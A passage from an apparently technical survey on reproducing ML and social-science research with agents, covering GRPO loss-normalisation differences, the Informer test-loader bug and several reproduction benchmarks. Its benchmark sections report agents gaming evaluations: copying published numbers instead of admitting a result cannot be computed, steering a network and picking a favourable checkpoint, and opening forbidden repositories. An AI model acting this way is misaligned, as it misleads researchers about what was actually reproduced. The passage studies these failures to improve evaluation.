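Elsewhere the choice did matter, though not always as Liu and colleagues would predict. In *Part I* (2025), a comparison of training tricks for reasoning models, the token average worked better on a base model, while the per-answer average usually worked better on a model that had already learned to follow instructions. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) compared the two averages on two model sizes at two learning rates, and the per-answer average did better in three of the four comparisons. With the smaller model at the lower learning rate, it scored 16.54% and the token average scored 12.24%. With the larger model, it trailed by 0.86 points at the lower rate and led by 2.82 at the higher, so testing that model at only one learning rate could have favored either average.

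The sharpest reversal comes from *FlashREINFORCE* (2026), which trained agents that use tools. It continued training from one saved model for about 150 steps under each rule. With the per-answer average, answers stayed near 2,500 tokens. With the token average, which many researchers had adopted to prevent runaway length, answers grew from 2,573 to 3,947 tokens, and the share that hit the length limit rose from 18.8% to 45.3%.

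*EviRover* (2026) offers an explanation that applies especially to agents, since a failing agent tends to search again and so writes more. In a group with two correct answers of 100 tokens each and two wrong answers of 1,000 tokens each, with advantages of +1 and −1, the per-answer average gives reward and penalty equal weight. Under the token average, the wrong answers hold 2,000 of the 2,200 tokens, so about 91% of the weight goes into making text less likely. The model therefore gets little training signal about what to write instead.

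*Balanced Aggregation* (2026) treats both the token average and the per-answer average as biased. The token average ties the balance between reward and penalty to length, while the per-answer average gives every answer equal weight however many tokens it contains. Dr. GRPO divides the sum by a constant, which gives long answers the same outsized share of an update as the token average does. Liu and colleagues are still right that this sum, before clipping, follows the gradient of expected reward on average. But an individual update may be noisy, and *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes Dr. GRPO as accepting higher gradient variance to reduce bias. The rule that matches the stated objective may therefore not be the one that trains best on a limited budget.

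Secondary accounts can mistake the cause of the length bias for its remedy. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, says that the token average causes the bias that Dr. GRPO removes, and it recommends the per-answer average instead. It also says that no GRPO paper has a length bias in its objective, although the formula in *DeepSeekMath* divides by answer length. An agent that followed this advice to correct the bias Liu and colleagues described would reintroduce it.

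### What libraries do now

Because of the correction, "GRPO" now refers to different losses in different libraries. TRL's GRPO trainer does not divide by answer length by default, and Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* cites Liu and colleagues as the reason. A parameter list for TRL, *grpo trainer*, gives the default loss type as "dapo", so anyone who wants the formula from *DeepSeekMath* has to request "grpo". Swift's *Loss Types*, by contrast, presents the per-answer average as the standard GRPO loss. *PrAg-PO* (2026) describes the token average as the usual choice in most libraries, including verl, and verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* lists three settings that a user must change to get Dr. GRPO.

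Even the name of the correction is ambiguous. inclusionAI's *Group Relative Policy Optimization Done Right (Dr.GRPO)* lists only the settings for normalising the advantage as differences between Dr. GRPO and GRPO in the AReaL library. Either the library's ordinary GRPO already avoids dividing by length, or its Dr. GRPO makes only one of the two corrections. An agent would have to read the code to find out which.

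An agent reproducing *DeepSeekMath* with TRL's defaults would therefore train with a loss that the paper does not describe, because the library's developers fixed a problem in the paper. The agent could also use the wrong settings. *DeepSeekMath* reports 64 answers per question and a coefficient of 0.04 for the penalty on drifting from the reference model. But according to a comment in TRL's index of papers, *DeepSeekMath* doesn't specify its hyperparameters, and Hugging Face suggests values from a later DeepSeek paper, including 16 answers per question and a coefficient of 0.001.

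The token average also depends on which answers the code pools before dividing. *Gazal-R1* (2025), which describes a medical reasoning model, notes that its code averages over each local batch, the portion of the data it handles at once, so results vary slightly with the size of that portion. With one answer per local batch, the token average becomes the per-answer average. A user who reduced the local batch to one answer to save memory would therefore bring back the length bias without changing the loss setting.

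### Why five matching codebases proved so little

Before March 2025, a developer who doubted the division by length could have checked several respected libraries and found it in all of them. Their agreement would have been reassuring if each team had derived the loss independently. If each of five independent teams had a 10% chance of making this mistake, the chance that all five made it would be 1 in 100,000. But if all five had taken the step from one source with the same 10% chance of error, the chance that all were wrong would be 10%, and the four extra codebases would add no evidence.

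Liu and colleagues speculate that the habit has a common source in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Pretraining code packs the text into blocks of a fixed length, so averaging over a block divides by a constant and does no harm. Answers in reinforcement learning vary in length, so the same averaging changes how much each token counts. Developers could have carried the habit over without copying one another's files, so a search for duplicated code might not reveal the connection.

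The shared step also weakened the evidence that growth in answer length is a robust effect of learning to reason. Several teams had reproduced the growth with different algorithms and codebases, but Liu and colleagues point out that SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero used PPO code with the same division that GRPO has in its formula, so those two projects' results were not independent of the suspected cause.

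An agent can learn more from a test that does not rely on other people's code. It could give the loss function two wrong answers, one of 100 tokens and one of 1,000, with equal advantages, and compare the gradient on a token from each. A tenfold difference would show that the loss is averaged within each answer. The agent should run the test with the batch settings it plans to use in training, because a loss averaged over all tokens gives equal gradients when both answers are in the same local batch, but not when they are in separate ones.

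## Time-series forecasting: a test-set error copied from one repository to the next

In time-series forecasting, a coding error made test scores depend on batch size, the number of examples a program processes at once. A forecasting model receives past measurements, such as hourly readings from an electricity transformer, and predicts the next few hundred values. The code released with Informer, a model whose paper won a best-paper award at the AAAI conference in 2021, silently skipped part of the test data, and the batch size determined how much. Later teams reused that code. Nobody publicised the error for almost three years, and some repositories still contain it.

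### How the code lost test data

Researchers hold back the last part of a series for testing and cut it into overlapping windows, each starting one time step after the previous one. In each window the model takes some past values and predicts the next H values, where H is the horizon. *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?* (Ait Yahia, El Mahdaouy and Berrada, 2026) describes the standard score as the squared error averaged over all test windows, so lower is better.

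The data loader groups the windows into batches, and the last batch is usually incomplete. With the setting drop_last=True, the loader discards it. This does little harm in training, where shuffling changes which windows are dropped each time. But Informer's code also used the setting in testing, where the windows stay in chronological order, so it always discarded the latest windows.

Suppose there are 100 test windows. With a batch size of 32, the loader fills three batches and discards windows 97 to 100. With a batch size of 64, it fills one batch and discards windows 65 to 100. If a model's error is 0.3 on the first 90 windows and 0.9 on the last ten, its true average is 0.36. The program would report 0.34 with a batch size of 32 and 0.30 with a batch size of 64, although the forecasts are identical.

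If a paper says its test set is the last four months of a series but the code evaluates on somewhat less data, the paper and code conflict over a step that both specify. In Baumgärtner and Gurevych's terms, this is a difference that affects evaluation.

### Which projects inherited it

Luke Darlow of the University of Edinburgh found the error. A notice in the repository for FITS, a very small forecasting model, then traced it to Informer and acknowledged that the FITS code contained it too. The notice listed eight other projects as affected: Informer, Autoformer, FEDformer, FiLM, DLinear, PatchTST, TimesNet and iTransformer. It later cleared TimesNet and iTransformer, which test one window at a time and so never have an incomplete batch. An agent that searched repositories for the faulty line would also have wrongly included these two unless it checked the batch size.

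In September 2026, Ait Yahia and colleagues examined the test loaders in 16 official repositories chosen for a survey of small forecasting models. Nine kept every window. S-Mamba had the faulty setting but, like TimesNet, tested one window at a time. The other six (RTSF, FreTS, Amplifier, PITS, TimeKAN and xPatch) still dropped the last batch by default. RTSF's last commit predates the notice, but the other five received commits after it, and Amplifier received one as late as March 2026.

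DLinear's repository is among the nine that now keep every window, so an agent that reran DLinear from the current code could get a worse score than the paper reports and wrongly conclude that the result does not reproduce. The agent would need the old setting and the original batch size to match the paper.

### Did all methods suffer equally?

If every method loses the same windows, a comparison between them might still be fair. According to Ait Yahia and colleagues, xPatch's developers keep the setting for a related reason, to make their default results match published baselines (the older methods a new one is compared with), and they point readers to separate results without the setting.

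*TFB* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a forecasting benchmark, provides the best test of this defence. It scores three methods on ETTh2, a set of hourly electricity-transformer data, with drop_last switched on at six batch sizes. The test series has 2,880 steps, so a horizon of 336 gives 2,880 − 336 + 1 = 2,545 windows. The table's counts of dropped windows follow from that total.

| Batch size | Windows dropped | PatchTST | DLinear | FEDformer |
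|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.4203 | 0.4874 | 0.4120 |
| 32 | 17 | 0.4138 | 0.4831 | 0.4084 |
| 64 | 49 | 0.3999 | 0.4726 | 0.4022 |
| 128 | 113 | 0.3750 | 0.4539 | 0.3921 |
| 256 | 241 | 0.3561 | 0.4360 | 0.3825 |
| 512 | 497 | 0.3483 | 0.4251 | 0.3736 |

All three methods appear to improve as the loader discards more data. Between the smallest and largest batch sizes, PatchTST's error falls by 17%, DLinear's by 13% and FEDformer's by 9%. FEDformer beats PatchTST at a batch size of 32 but loses to it at 64, so giving every method the same batch size doesn't settle which is better.

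The scores also suggest why. If each column comes from one trained model and all the scores use the 336-step horizon, PatchTST's average error is 0.348 on the first 2,048 windows and about 0.72 on the last 497, while FEDformer's is 0.374 and about 0.57. So PatchTST does better than FEDformer on the early windows but worse on the late ones, which the loader removes. The end of this series seems unusually hard to predict, perhaps because it is furthest in time from the training data.

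The error removed different test windows for different methods. The faulty code used one batch-size setting for both training and testing, so a team that chose larger batches to improve training also shortened its test set. The FITS developers, for instance, found that their model benefits from large batches and settled on 128, while TimesNet was tested on every window.

The defence is stronger for long test series. The loader always drops fewer windows than the batch size, so the largest share it can drop shrinks as the number of windows grows. ETTm1 has readings every 15 minutes and about 11,200 test windows at the same horizon. With a batch size of 128, the loader would drop 49 of them, or 0.4%, compared with 4.4% on ETTh2.

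### Whether published rankings changed

After correcting the loader, the FITS developers reran the affected baselines except FiLM, whose results they could not reproduce. *SparseTSF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2024) has older scores for the same methods in its main results and corrected comparisons in an appendix. The next table compares the two sets of scores for PatchTST and gives the number of windows that a batch size of 128 would drop.

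| Horizon | Dropped at batch size 128 | ETTh1, old score | ETTh1, rerun | ETTh2, old score | ETTh2, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 97 of 2,785 | 0.370 | 0.385 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| 192 | 1 of 2,689 | 0.413 | 0.413 | 0.341 | 0.338 |
| 336 | 113 of 2,545 | 0.422 | 0.440 | 0.329 | 0.367 |
| 720 | 113 of 2,161 | 0.447 | 0.456 | 0.379 | 0.391 |

In the old ETTh2 scores, PatchTST seems to predict 336 hours ahead more accurately than 192, which would be surprising. In the rerun, the longer forecast is less accurate. The dropped windows offer a simple explanation, since at a batch size of 128 the loader would discard 113 windows at the longer horizon and only one at the shorter.

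Some rankings changed. On ETTh1 at the shortest horizon, PatchTST had a lower error than FEDformer in the old scores (0.370 to 0.376) but a higher one in the rerun (0.385 to 0.375). PatchTST also beat FITS in three of the eight settings before the correction and in none after it. That second change favours the FITS developers, who ran the new tests. They repeated the parameter search for their own model but kept the baselines' original settings, except for DLinear's learning rate. They published their training logs, so others can check the runs.

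The loader doesn't explain every change between the old and new scores. DLinear's error on ETTh1 at a horizon of 192 rose from 0.405 to 0.443. But at that horizon, a batch size of 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 leaves out only one window of 2,689, and that window would need an error above 100 to account for the rise. Something else must have differed between the runs, such as the training or the settings. Isolating the loader's effect would require scoring the same saved model twice, with and without the last batch.

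Rankings are also unstable for other reasons. Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2025), in *There are no Champions in Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, trained more than 3,500 networks on 14 datasets and found no consistent winner among five leading models. On a smaller group of datasets, leaving out one of the four horizons at a time produced three different winners. Abdelmalak, Madhusudhanan and colleagues (2025) found that failing to tune how much past data each model receives can also reverse rankings. So the dropped batch changed some comparisons, mostly on small datasets, but correcting it would not have produced a stable ranking.

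### How the error spread

The mistake spread most directly through copied code. The faulty setting was in the data loader, which a team proposing a new model has little reason to rewrite. Correcting it was also slightly awkward, because a developer who changed only that setting would get an error message. The next part of the program required all batches to be the same size. The FITS notice therefore gives a second change, which joins the batches end to end, and suggests that this error message may be why everyone dropped the last batch.

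Fixing the loader can introduce another error if the program averages batch scores without weighting them by batch size, because each example in a smaller final batch then counts too much. *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (2021) describes this mistake in Keras, a widely used software library. With three examples and a batch size of 2, the last example received half the weight instead of a third. The FITS fix avoids this by joining all the forecasts before computing the error.

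The error also spread through copied scores. A new forecasting paper usually compares its model with several older ones, and copying their published scores is much less work than running the models again. The faulty test then affects the new comparison even if the new paper's code is correct. *XCTFormer* (2026) keeps the last batch and weights each batch by its size, but takes some baseline scores from an earlier paper and from the models' original papers. Those scores are comparable with its own only if those papers also tested on every window.

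Researchers had little reason to look for the fault, because a team that inherited both the loader and the old scores would find that its baselines reproduced well. If a team corrected the loader when others had not, its model would be at a disadvantage. The correction could worsen a model's score by more than the improvement a new paper reported. On ETTh2 at a horizon of 336, PatchTST's score worsened by 0.038 in the corrected rerun, while Lin and colleagues reported that SparseTSF improved on the best older method by 0.017 in the same setting.

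News of the correction spread less widely than the code. Xu, Zeng and Xu (2023) mention a "long-standing bug" in a footnote to the FITS paper and refer readers to the repository for details. A blogger on the Chinese programming site CSDN dates the discovery to 25 December, evidently of 2023, in *影响6个时序Baselines模型的代码Bug* ("A code bug affecting six time-series baseline models"). The blogger had taken up forecasting research around that time and learned of the error only later, while reading the FITS code.

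### What newer papers and benchmarks do

Many researchers now address the problem. *Scaling Law for Time Series Forecasting* (2024), *K²VAE* (2025) and *Aurora* (2025) all state that they keep the last batch in testing, and *K²VAE* and *Aurora* do so for every baseline. Aurora's baselines include TimeKAN, whose repository still drops the last batch by default. A reader who finds different TimeKAN scores in Aurora and in TimeKAN's repository could easily attribute the difference to the model or its tuning.

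Shared benchmarks can remove the choice from individual teams. According to Hicsonmez and colleagues, TSFM-Bench (2025) standardises how programs split and load the data. *It's TIME* (2026) uses non-overlapping windows and sets their number to the length of the test period divided by the horizon, rounded down. With 2,880 steps and a horizon of 336, that gives eight windows and leaves 192 steps unused. This rule also ignores some data, but readers know how much, and the amount doesn't depend on the model's batch size.

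Uncorrected scores still circulate. Ait Yahia and colleagues wanted to show how the amount of past data affects two models, but the results for one were uncorrected. They printed both sets of results with a warning not to compare the models with each other. They advise using only corrected tables for comparisons across papers, so readers need to know which tables are corrected.

### What an agent could have noticed, and when

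An agent could have found the error as soon as Informer's code was public, without knowing anything about forecasting, by scoring one trained model at two test batch sizes. The two scores should match apart from rounding, and a larger difference means that the test depends on something it shouldn't. The check requires no training, so it takes little compute.

An even easier check is for the agent to compare the number of windows the test period should contain with the number the program scored. For ETTh2 at a horizon of 336, a program with a batch size of 128 would have scored 2,432 windows instead of 2,545. Counting can reveal a difference of even one window. *Training on the Future* (2026), an audit of methods that keep adapting a forecasting model during testing, found that another team's program produced 12,171 windows on ETTh2 while its own produced 12,170. The audit then matched the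 forecasts by starting point so that every method was scored on the same data.

Before the notice appeared, comparing repositories would not have revealed the error, because the best-known ones shared the loader. The published scores gave only a hint of it. PatchTST scored better at the longer horizon on ETTh2, which was a reason to look at the test code, but SparseTSF shows a similar, much smaller reversal that is within its variation between runs.

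From late December 2023, an agent could also have learned of the error from the FITS repository, though not from the papers whose scores it affected. An agent that opened only PatchTST's paper and code would have had to find the problem itself. If it copied the loader into a new project, or the old scores into a new table, it would have passed the error on as human researchers did. An agent can prevent this by recording the commit, the test batch size and the number of windows scored for any score it borrows, or by marking them as unknown.

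## PaperBench, CORE-Bench and social-science reproduction: tests that fix the authoritative source in advance

Many tests of research agents ask them to reproduce published work, but few make them choose between a paper and its code. The designers usually decide beforehand which source is authoritative, meaning the agent must follow it if the two conflict, and they often withhold the other. An agent can therefore score well without noticing that the two disagree.

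### PaperBench: following the paper

In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from ICML 2024. The agent receives the paper and a document of clarifications, and must write all the code itself, including a script that regenerates the results. It may browse the web but may not open the authors' repository or anyone else's replication. The researchers searched the agents' logs for forbidden addresses and gave a score of zero to the 10 runs, out of 646, that had used them.

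The benchmark then runs the agent's script on a fresh machine, and a language model grades the outcome against a rubric. Each rubric is a tree that ends in narrow pass-or-fail criteria, 8,316 of them across the 20 papers, and the score is their weighted average. Some criteria test whether the code implements a step correctly, others whether that step ran, and others whether the results match the paper's. The grading instructions describe the paper as the "ground truth" for a correct implementation. The authors' own code might not get full marks, because such repositories are often incomplete or contain bugs, as Starace and colleagues found.

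For PaperBench, researchers contacted 42 authors to find 20 who would take part, and they excluded papers with too little detail to replicate from the text. One author of each paper helped write its rubric, and the researchers put the author's clarifications into the document that the agent receives. These clarifications make the scores fairer, since an agent doesn't lose marks for failing to guess an unpublished setting. But they also remove much of the difficulty of a real conflict, because someone has already found the gap and asked the author. Such answers may help a lot, since Raff's reimplementations succeeded more often when the authors helped.

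The method also depends on the author remembering what the paper got wrong. If PianoMime had been one of the 20 papers, its first author could have supplied the reward that the released code uses. Without that clarification, an agent that implemented the paper's imprecise description would have passed.

In PaperBench's original tests, the best agent in the main setup used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and scored 21.0%. It earned 35.4% of the credit for writing correct code but 0.7% for matching results. People with doctoral training in machine learning also scored much higher on code, and their best attempts at three papers averaged 72.4% for code, 8.9% for results and 41.4% overall. A PaperBench score has therefore mostly measured how well code fits a paper's description. The grading model was least reliable on these code criteria, where its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum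 of 1, was 0.72, compared with 0.94 on result criteria.

Newer agents score higher. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) reports 29.45% for GPT-5.5 and 33.73% for its own system, AiScientist, running on GLM-5. The paper used a different grading model, so its scores are only roughly comparable with those from 2025. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), a separate benchmark with 93 tasks from several disciplines, reports an average partial-credit score of 59.08% for GPT-6-Astra, which exceeded 90% on only 13 tasks.

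### CORE-Bench: following the code

Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) tested in *CORE-Bench* whether agents could rerun released code. They chose 90 papers from computer science, social science and medicine, all with code they had managed to run themselves. In the hardest version, the agent receives the repository and its written instructions. It has to install the software, work out the right command, run the code and answer questions about the output, such as a model's test accuracy.

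CORE-Bench takes its correct answers from the code, which Siegel and colleagues ran three times for each paper. It accepts any answer within a 95% prediction interval, the range in which another run should fall. If the three runs gave accuracies of 90.0, 90.2 and 90.4, the interval would extend from about 89.2 to 91.2, and an agent that answered 93 would be wrong even if the paper reported 93. Siegel and colleagues state that they are measuring whether agents can reproduce the code's output, not whether the paper's numbers are correct, so they saw no need to include irreproducible papers.

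The best agent in 2024 scored 21% on the hardest version of CORE-Bench. In December 2025 the developers declared the benchmark solved. Claude Opus 4.5 with the Claude Code software scored 77.78% under automatic grading and 95.5% after people checked the answers, according to the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard.

*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* explains the gap. When all three of the researchers' runs had produced the same number, only that exact number was accepted, so a tiny rounding difference counted as an error. Some questions also had more than one valid interpretation, and the agent often used a correct method that the developers had not expected. These problems mattered little when most agents failed anyway. They also matter when a paper and its code disagree, because an agent with a good reason to depart from the expected method gets no credit unless someone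 reads its work.

### Rebuilding social-science results without the code

Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, start from the premise that "publications, not code, communicate scientific research and serve as the source of truth". If so, the original data and a description of the methods should be enough to recover a paper's results. They tested this on 48 papers in economics and political science. The Institute for Replication, which organises checks of published social science, had already classified them all as fully reproducible with the authors' code. When an attempt failed, the published numbers were therefore probably still obtainable.

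A language model first reads the paper and writes a structured description of its methods, leaving out the results. The system also copies each results table with the numbers removed. A separate agent then receives the description, the empty tables and the data, and writes Python programs to fill in the tables. This agent doesn't see the paper or the authors' code. In preliminary trials, agents that had access to the results often copied them, so the researchers also checked which files each agent had opened and whether it had typed in numbers instead of calculating them.

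Another program compares every number with the original and grades it from A to F. A result within 2% gets an A, and one within 20% gets a B. An error of 60% or more, or the wrong sign, gets an E, and a missing result gets an F.

Kohler and colleagues tested seven combinations of language model and agent software. Depending on the combination, 75% to 91% of the reproduced regression coefficients had the same sign as the original, and the best three combinations reached about 85% to 91%. Guessing "positive" every time would have been right for 68%. The best agent, GPT-5.4 running in OpenCode, also produced more than 80% of its coefficients within 1.96 original standard errors of the original values, the usual margin for a 95% confidence interval.

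These percentages leave out coefficients that an agent failed to produce. The best agent produced 86% of all coefficients, so it recovered the correct sign for roughly 78% of the full set. Whole tables were harder to reproduce, and the highest share with an average grade of A or B was about 60%.

Results also varied when the same agent repeated a task. In 25% to 32% of comparisons between runs, the two estimates of a coefficient differed by more than 1.96 times the original standard error. A single divergent estimate is therefore weak evidence that a paper misdescribes its code.

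### Assigning each failure to a cause

For tables that averaged below a B, another agent compared the new program with the original code to find the step that caused the difference, then traced that step back through the paper and the extracted description. It recorded an "original error" if the paper omitted or contradicted what the code did. It attributed the fault to the extraction if the paper was clear but the description was wrong or incomplete, and to the reimplementing agent if that agent had not followed a clear description. Missing data was a separate category.

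Original errors were the largest category, followed by agent errors, which made up a fairly small share of the total for the strongest agents. This supports the researchers' view that incomplete papers are an important obstacle, but the ranking is tentative. People who checked a sample agreed that 49 of 53 differences were meaningful, but they confirmed only 33 of 49 assigned causes, were unsure about ten and rejected six. The share of agent errors also changed when Claude was used to assign the causes.

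The category of original errors combines omissions from papers with differences between papers and their code, so its size doesn't measure how often the two contradicted each other. All three examples that Kohler and colleagues describe in detail are omissions. In one, the paper omitted the number that identified Democrats in the data. Claude Code assumed 100, while GPT-5.4 in OpenCode assumed 200, which matched the authors' code. Claude Code's table received a C and GPT-5.4's received a B.

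The paper had the same gap in both cases, but the second agent happened to fill it correctly. Kohler and colleagues note that stronger agents fail this way less often because they resolve more ambiguities correctly, often without anyone noticing. Counting failures therefore makes papers look better documented as agents improve. To learn how many gaps the papers contain, agents would have to list all their assumptions, including the ones that turned out to be correct.

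By the end of their paper, the researchers revise their premise and conclude that code should be the authority on what the original authors did, while the original paper explains why. Their method of assigning causes was already close to this view, since it treated the original authors' code as the correct version of each step.

This division suits their 48 papers because the Institute for Replication had confirmed that the released code produces the published results. It is less safe when nobody has confirmed this. For example, the bioinformatics researchers uploaded an old version of their code by mistake, so it was a poor guide to what they did.

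### What rewards for matching results teach

Developers can also train agents on such scores, and the scoring rules then influence what the agents learn to do. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) introduces Replica, a collection of 310 tasks built from 100 papers. In each task, the agent receives a paper with one results figure removed. It has an hour and a seventh of a GPU to recreate the figure, if necessary by running a smaller version of the experiment. The researchers used 242 of the tasks to train Faraday, a 27-billion-parameter model that directs a larger coding agent.

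Faraday's reward comes from a language model that can inspect its code, its full record of actions and the original figure. The judge gives a score between 0 and 1 on each of five dimensions, and the reward is their average:

- how closely the new figure resembles the original
- how well the replication supports the paper's claim
- whether the experiment implements and tests what the paper describes
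- how well the agent used its computing budget
- whether it followed its instructions and avoided cheating

Resemblance to the figure and support for the claim together make up 40% of the reward, and both depend on agreement with the published result. None of the five dimensions specifically covers reporting a conflict. A judge might credit an honest report under the last one, but its description mentions only following instructions and avoiding cheating.

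A paper may omit a step that its result depends on. An agent that implements the text faithfully, fails to obtain the result and explains why might then score 0 on the figure and the claim and 1 on everything else, for a reward of 0.6. Another agent might add an undisclosed adjustment that produces the expected curve, which it can do without seeing the figure because a paper's text usually describes the main result. If the judge took 0.3 off each of the second agent's scores for implementation and integrity, that agent would still receive 0.88.

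These scores are invented, and Faraday's recorded behaviour is better than the example might suggest. In one task, a neural network failed to train, and Faraday's coding agent tried to set the network's weights by hand. Faraday stopped the agent and found a training method that worked. A competing agent based on GPT-5.5, on the same task, steered the network towards the desired behaviour and then selected a favourable saved version. However, Falck and colleagues chose their examples from the tasks on which Faraday had the largest lead.

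Faraday beat both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 60% of the tasks from scientific fields outside its training. Its advantage in average scores came from producing figures closer to the originals, supporting the papers' claims better and running deeper experiments. It only matched Claude on integrity and faithful implementation. So the evidence that this training helps an agent reproduce published results is stronger than the evidence that it makes the agent more faithful or candid than the best existing models.

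A simpler experiment shows that published numbers can mislead an agent even without such training. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) introduces SocSci-Repro-Bench, which has 221 tasks from 54 papers. Agents receive a paper's data and code and must report particular results. Ten tasks are impossible because some material is missing, and the correct response is to report that. The researchers ran every task three times, first without the paper and then with it.

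| | Claude Code, without paper | Claude Code, with paper | Codex, without paper | Codex, with paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 221 tasks | 93.4% | 94.5% | 62.1% | 65.4% |
| The 10 impossible tasks | 100% | 63.3% | 100% | 90.0% |

Each agent attempted ten tasks three times, so the last row corresponds to 11 wrong answers in 30 attempts for Claude Code and three in 30 for Codex. According to Alizadeh and colleagues, the agents tended to take the expected number from the paper instead of recognising that they could not calculate it. Ten tasks are too few for a precise estimate, but neither agent made this mistake when it did not have the paper.

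Overall accuracy rose at the same time, because the paper helped the agents with the other 211 tasks. A developer who rewarded overall accuracy would therefore have favoured the condition in which agents more often passed off a published number as a reproduced one. ReproBridge's auditor has also found numerical matches that were invalid. Alizadeh and colleagues report that subtle prompt changes can lead agents to search for an analysis that confirms the published result.

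### One conflict under four scoring systems

The forecasting error from the previous section shows how much an agent's score can depend on the scoring system. On one dataset, PatchTST had an error of 0.375 when the code dropped the last batch of 128 and 0.420 when it kept every test window. Suppose a paper reports 0.375 and says it uses the whole test period, but its code drops the last batch. The table applies each scoring system to two agents that otherwise do the same work.

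| Scoring system | Agent that keeps every window, as the paper states | Agent that drops the last batch, as the code does |
|---|---|---|
| PaperBench | Passes a criterion on the test procedure but may fail one on the result | May fail on the procedure but pass on the result |
| CORE-Bench | Wrong, because 0.420 is not what the code produces | Right |
| Kohler and colleagues | B, because 0.420 is 12% too high | A |
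| Replica | Gains for following the paper but may lose for the figure | Gains for the figure but may lose for departing from the paper |

The agent that keeps every window has the better estimate of PatchTST's accuracy. However, only PaperBench and Replica reward its choice of procedure, and all four tests can penalise the accuracy it reports. In PaperBench and in the study by Kohler and colleagues, the agent can't report the conflict because it never sees the authors' code. In CORE-Bench it could notice the conflict, but reporting it would not change the score.

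These tests are reasonable ways to measure whether an agent can implement a description or run someone else's program. A low score can also point to where a problem lies, as the work on assigning causes shows. But the scores don't measure whether an agent doing ordinary work would notice a conflict between a paper and its code, choose the right source for its purpose and tell anyone.

*REPRO-Bench* (2025) comes closer to that situation. It gives agents the paper, data and code for 112 social-science studies and asks them to judge how well the reproduced results agree with the paper's main findings. Alizadeh and colleagues put the best accuracy at 36.6%, with agents that are now out of date. The agent is still judging results, though, and these can reproduce perfectly even when the paper misdescribes the method.

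A direct test would give the agent both the paper and the code, include conflicts that people had already verified, and score the agent on finding each conflict and disclosing which source it followed. It would also need papers whose code matches the text, since otherwise an agent could score well by reporting a conflict every time.

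## SciCoQA: can language models find discrepancies by reading?

SciCoQA, the collection that supplied the sigmoid example, provides part of such a test. Baumgärtner and Gurevych gave language models a paper and its code, asked them to list every discrepancy, and compared the lists with conflicts that people had already confirmed. The models could not run the code, so the benchmark measures what they can find by reading. It has no set of papers known to match their code, and it doesn't test whether a model would follow the paper or the code when they disagree.

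### Building the dataset

The 92 real discrepancies come from two searches. In the first, Baumgärtner and Gurevych collected 10,636 issues (public messages in which users report problems) from 1,890 GitHub repositories linked to papers. They used a small language model to pick out 232 that seemed to describe a discrepancy, read those, and kept 59. In the second, they used GPT-5 to extract 132 possible discrepancies from 171 published attempts to reproduce a paper, and kept 65.

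Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 then checked these 124 cases against the papers and code, and the researchers settled disagreements between the two. This left 42 cases from GitHub and 50 from reproduction reports, covering 72 papers. This check favours discrepancies that a language model can recognise once someone has pointed them out, so the benchmark may be slightly easier than an ordinary audit.

SciCoQA excludes ordinary bugs and default settings that a user can override. This makes the answers clearer, but an agent still has to watch for both. If a paper gives a learning rate of 0.001 and the script defaults to 0.01, SciCoQA would not count this as a discrepancy when a command-line option could restore the paper's value. But an agent that ran the script without that option would train the model at ten times the paper's learning rate.

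Real cases are scarce, and most come from AI research, so Baumgärtner and Gurevych added 543 synthetic discrepancies. They had GPT-5 make small changes to the code of 204 papers, half of them from outside computer science. One of these papers describes a model that uses the parts of a protein within 20 ångströms of any atom in a small molecule. The altered code measures the distance from the molecule's centre instead. Most changes affect only a few lines in a single file.

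Another language model, GPT-OSS 20B, checks whether any item on a model's list matches the known discrepancy. It scored an F1 of 0.875 on 1,039 comparisons that the researchers had also labeled by hand. The main results include only recall, because an item that matches nothing in the dataset may be a false alarm or a real discrepancy that nobody had recorded.

### What the models found

The table gives the recall of four of the 22 models, with and without access to the paper.

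| Model | Real, paper and code | Real, code only | Synthetic, paper and code | Synthetic, code only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.7% | 25.0% | 56.4% | 42.0% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 46.7% | 23.9% | 64.3% | 39.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 42.4% | 17.4% | 47.1% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5 | 41.3% | 29.3% | 70.0% | 51.0% |

The two best models each found 43 of the 92 real discrepancies. GPT-5 found 38, but the gap is small enough that another sample of papers could reverse the order. GPT-5 Mini may also have beaten GPT-5 partly by reporting more discrepancies, an average of 5.3 per paper compared with 4.6. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) points out that a checker can reach any recall by flagging more, so a recall figure means little without the rate of false alarms.

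GPT-5's 70.0% on the synthetic cases is much higher than its score on real ones. It had an advantage because it wrote the synthetic changes, but the other leading models also did better on the synthetic cases, so these are probably easier to find. Models that did well on one set usually did well on the other (correlation 0.94). The synthetic cases are therefore useful for comparing models, but scores on them overestimate how many real conflicts a model would find.

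Without the paper, the eight best models' recall on real discrepancies fell by about half. They may still have found some because repositories often summarise the paper in a readme file, or because the models remembered the paper from training. Memory may also help when a model has the paper, since most of the top models did worst on papers from 2025, which were largely missing from their training data. A research agent will often work with papers newer than its training data, so the average score may overstate how well it would do on them.

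Long inputs also reduced recall. GPT-5 found 77.5% of discrepancies when all the relevant code came within the first 32,000 tokens of the prompt, but only 50.7% when some of it came after the first 131,000. Gemini 3.1 Pro's recall fell from 64.4% to 37.3%, even though it can accept about a million tokens, so its input still included the relevant code. These figures combine real and synthetic cases.

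### Why undocumented steps are hardest to find

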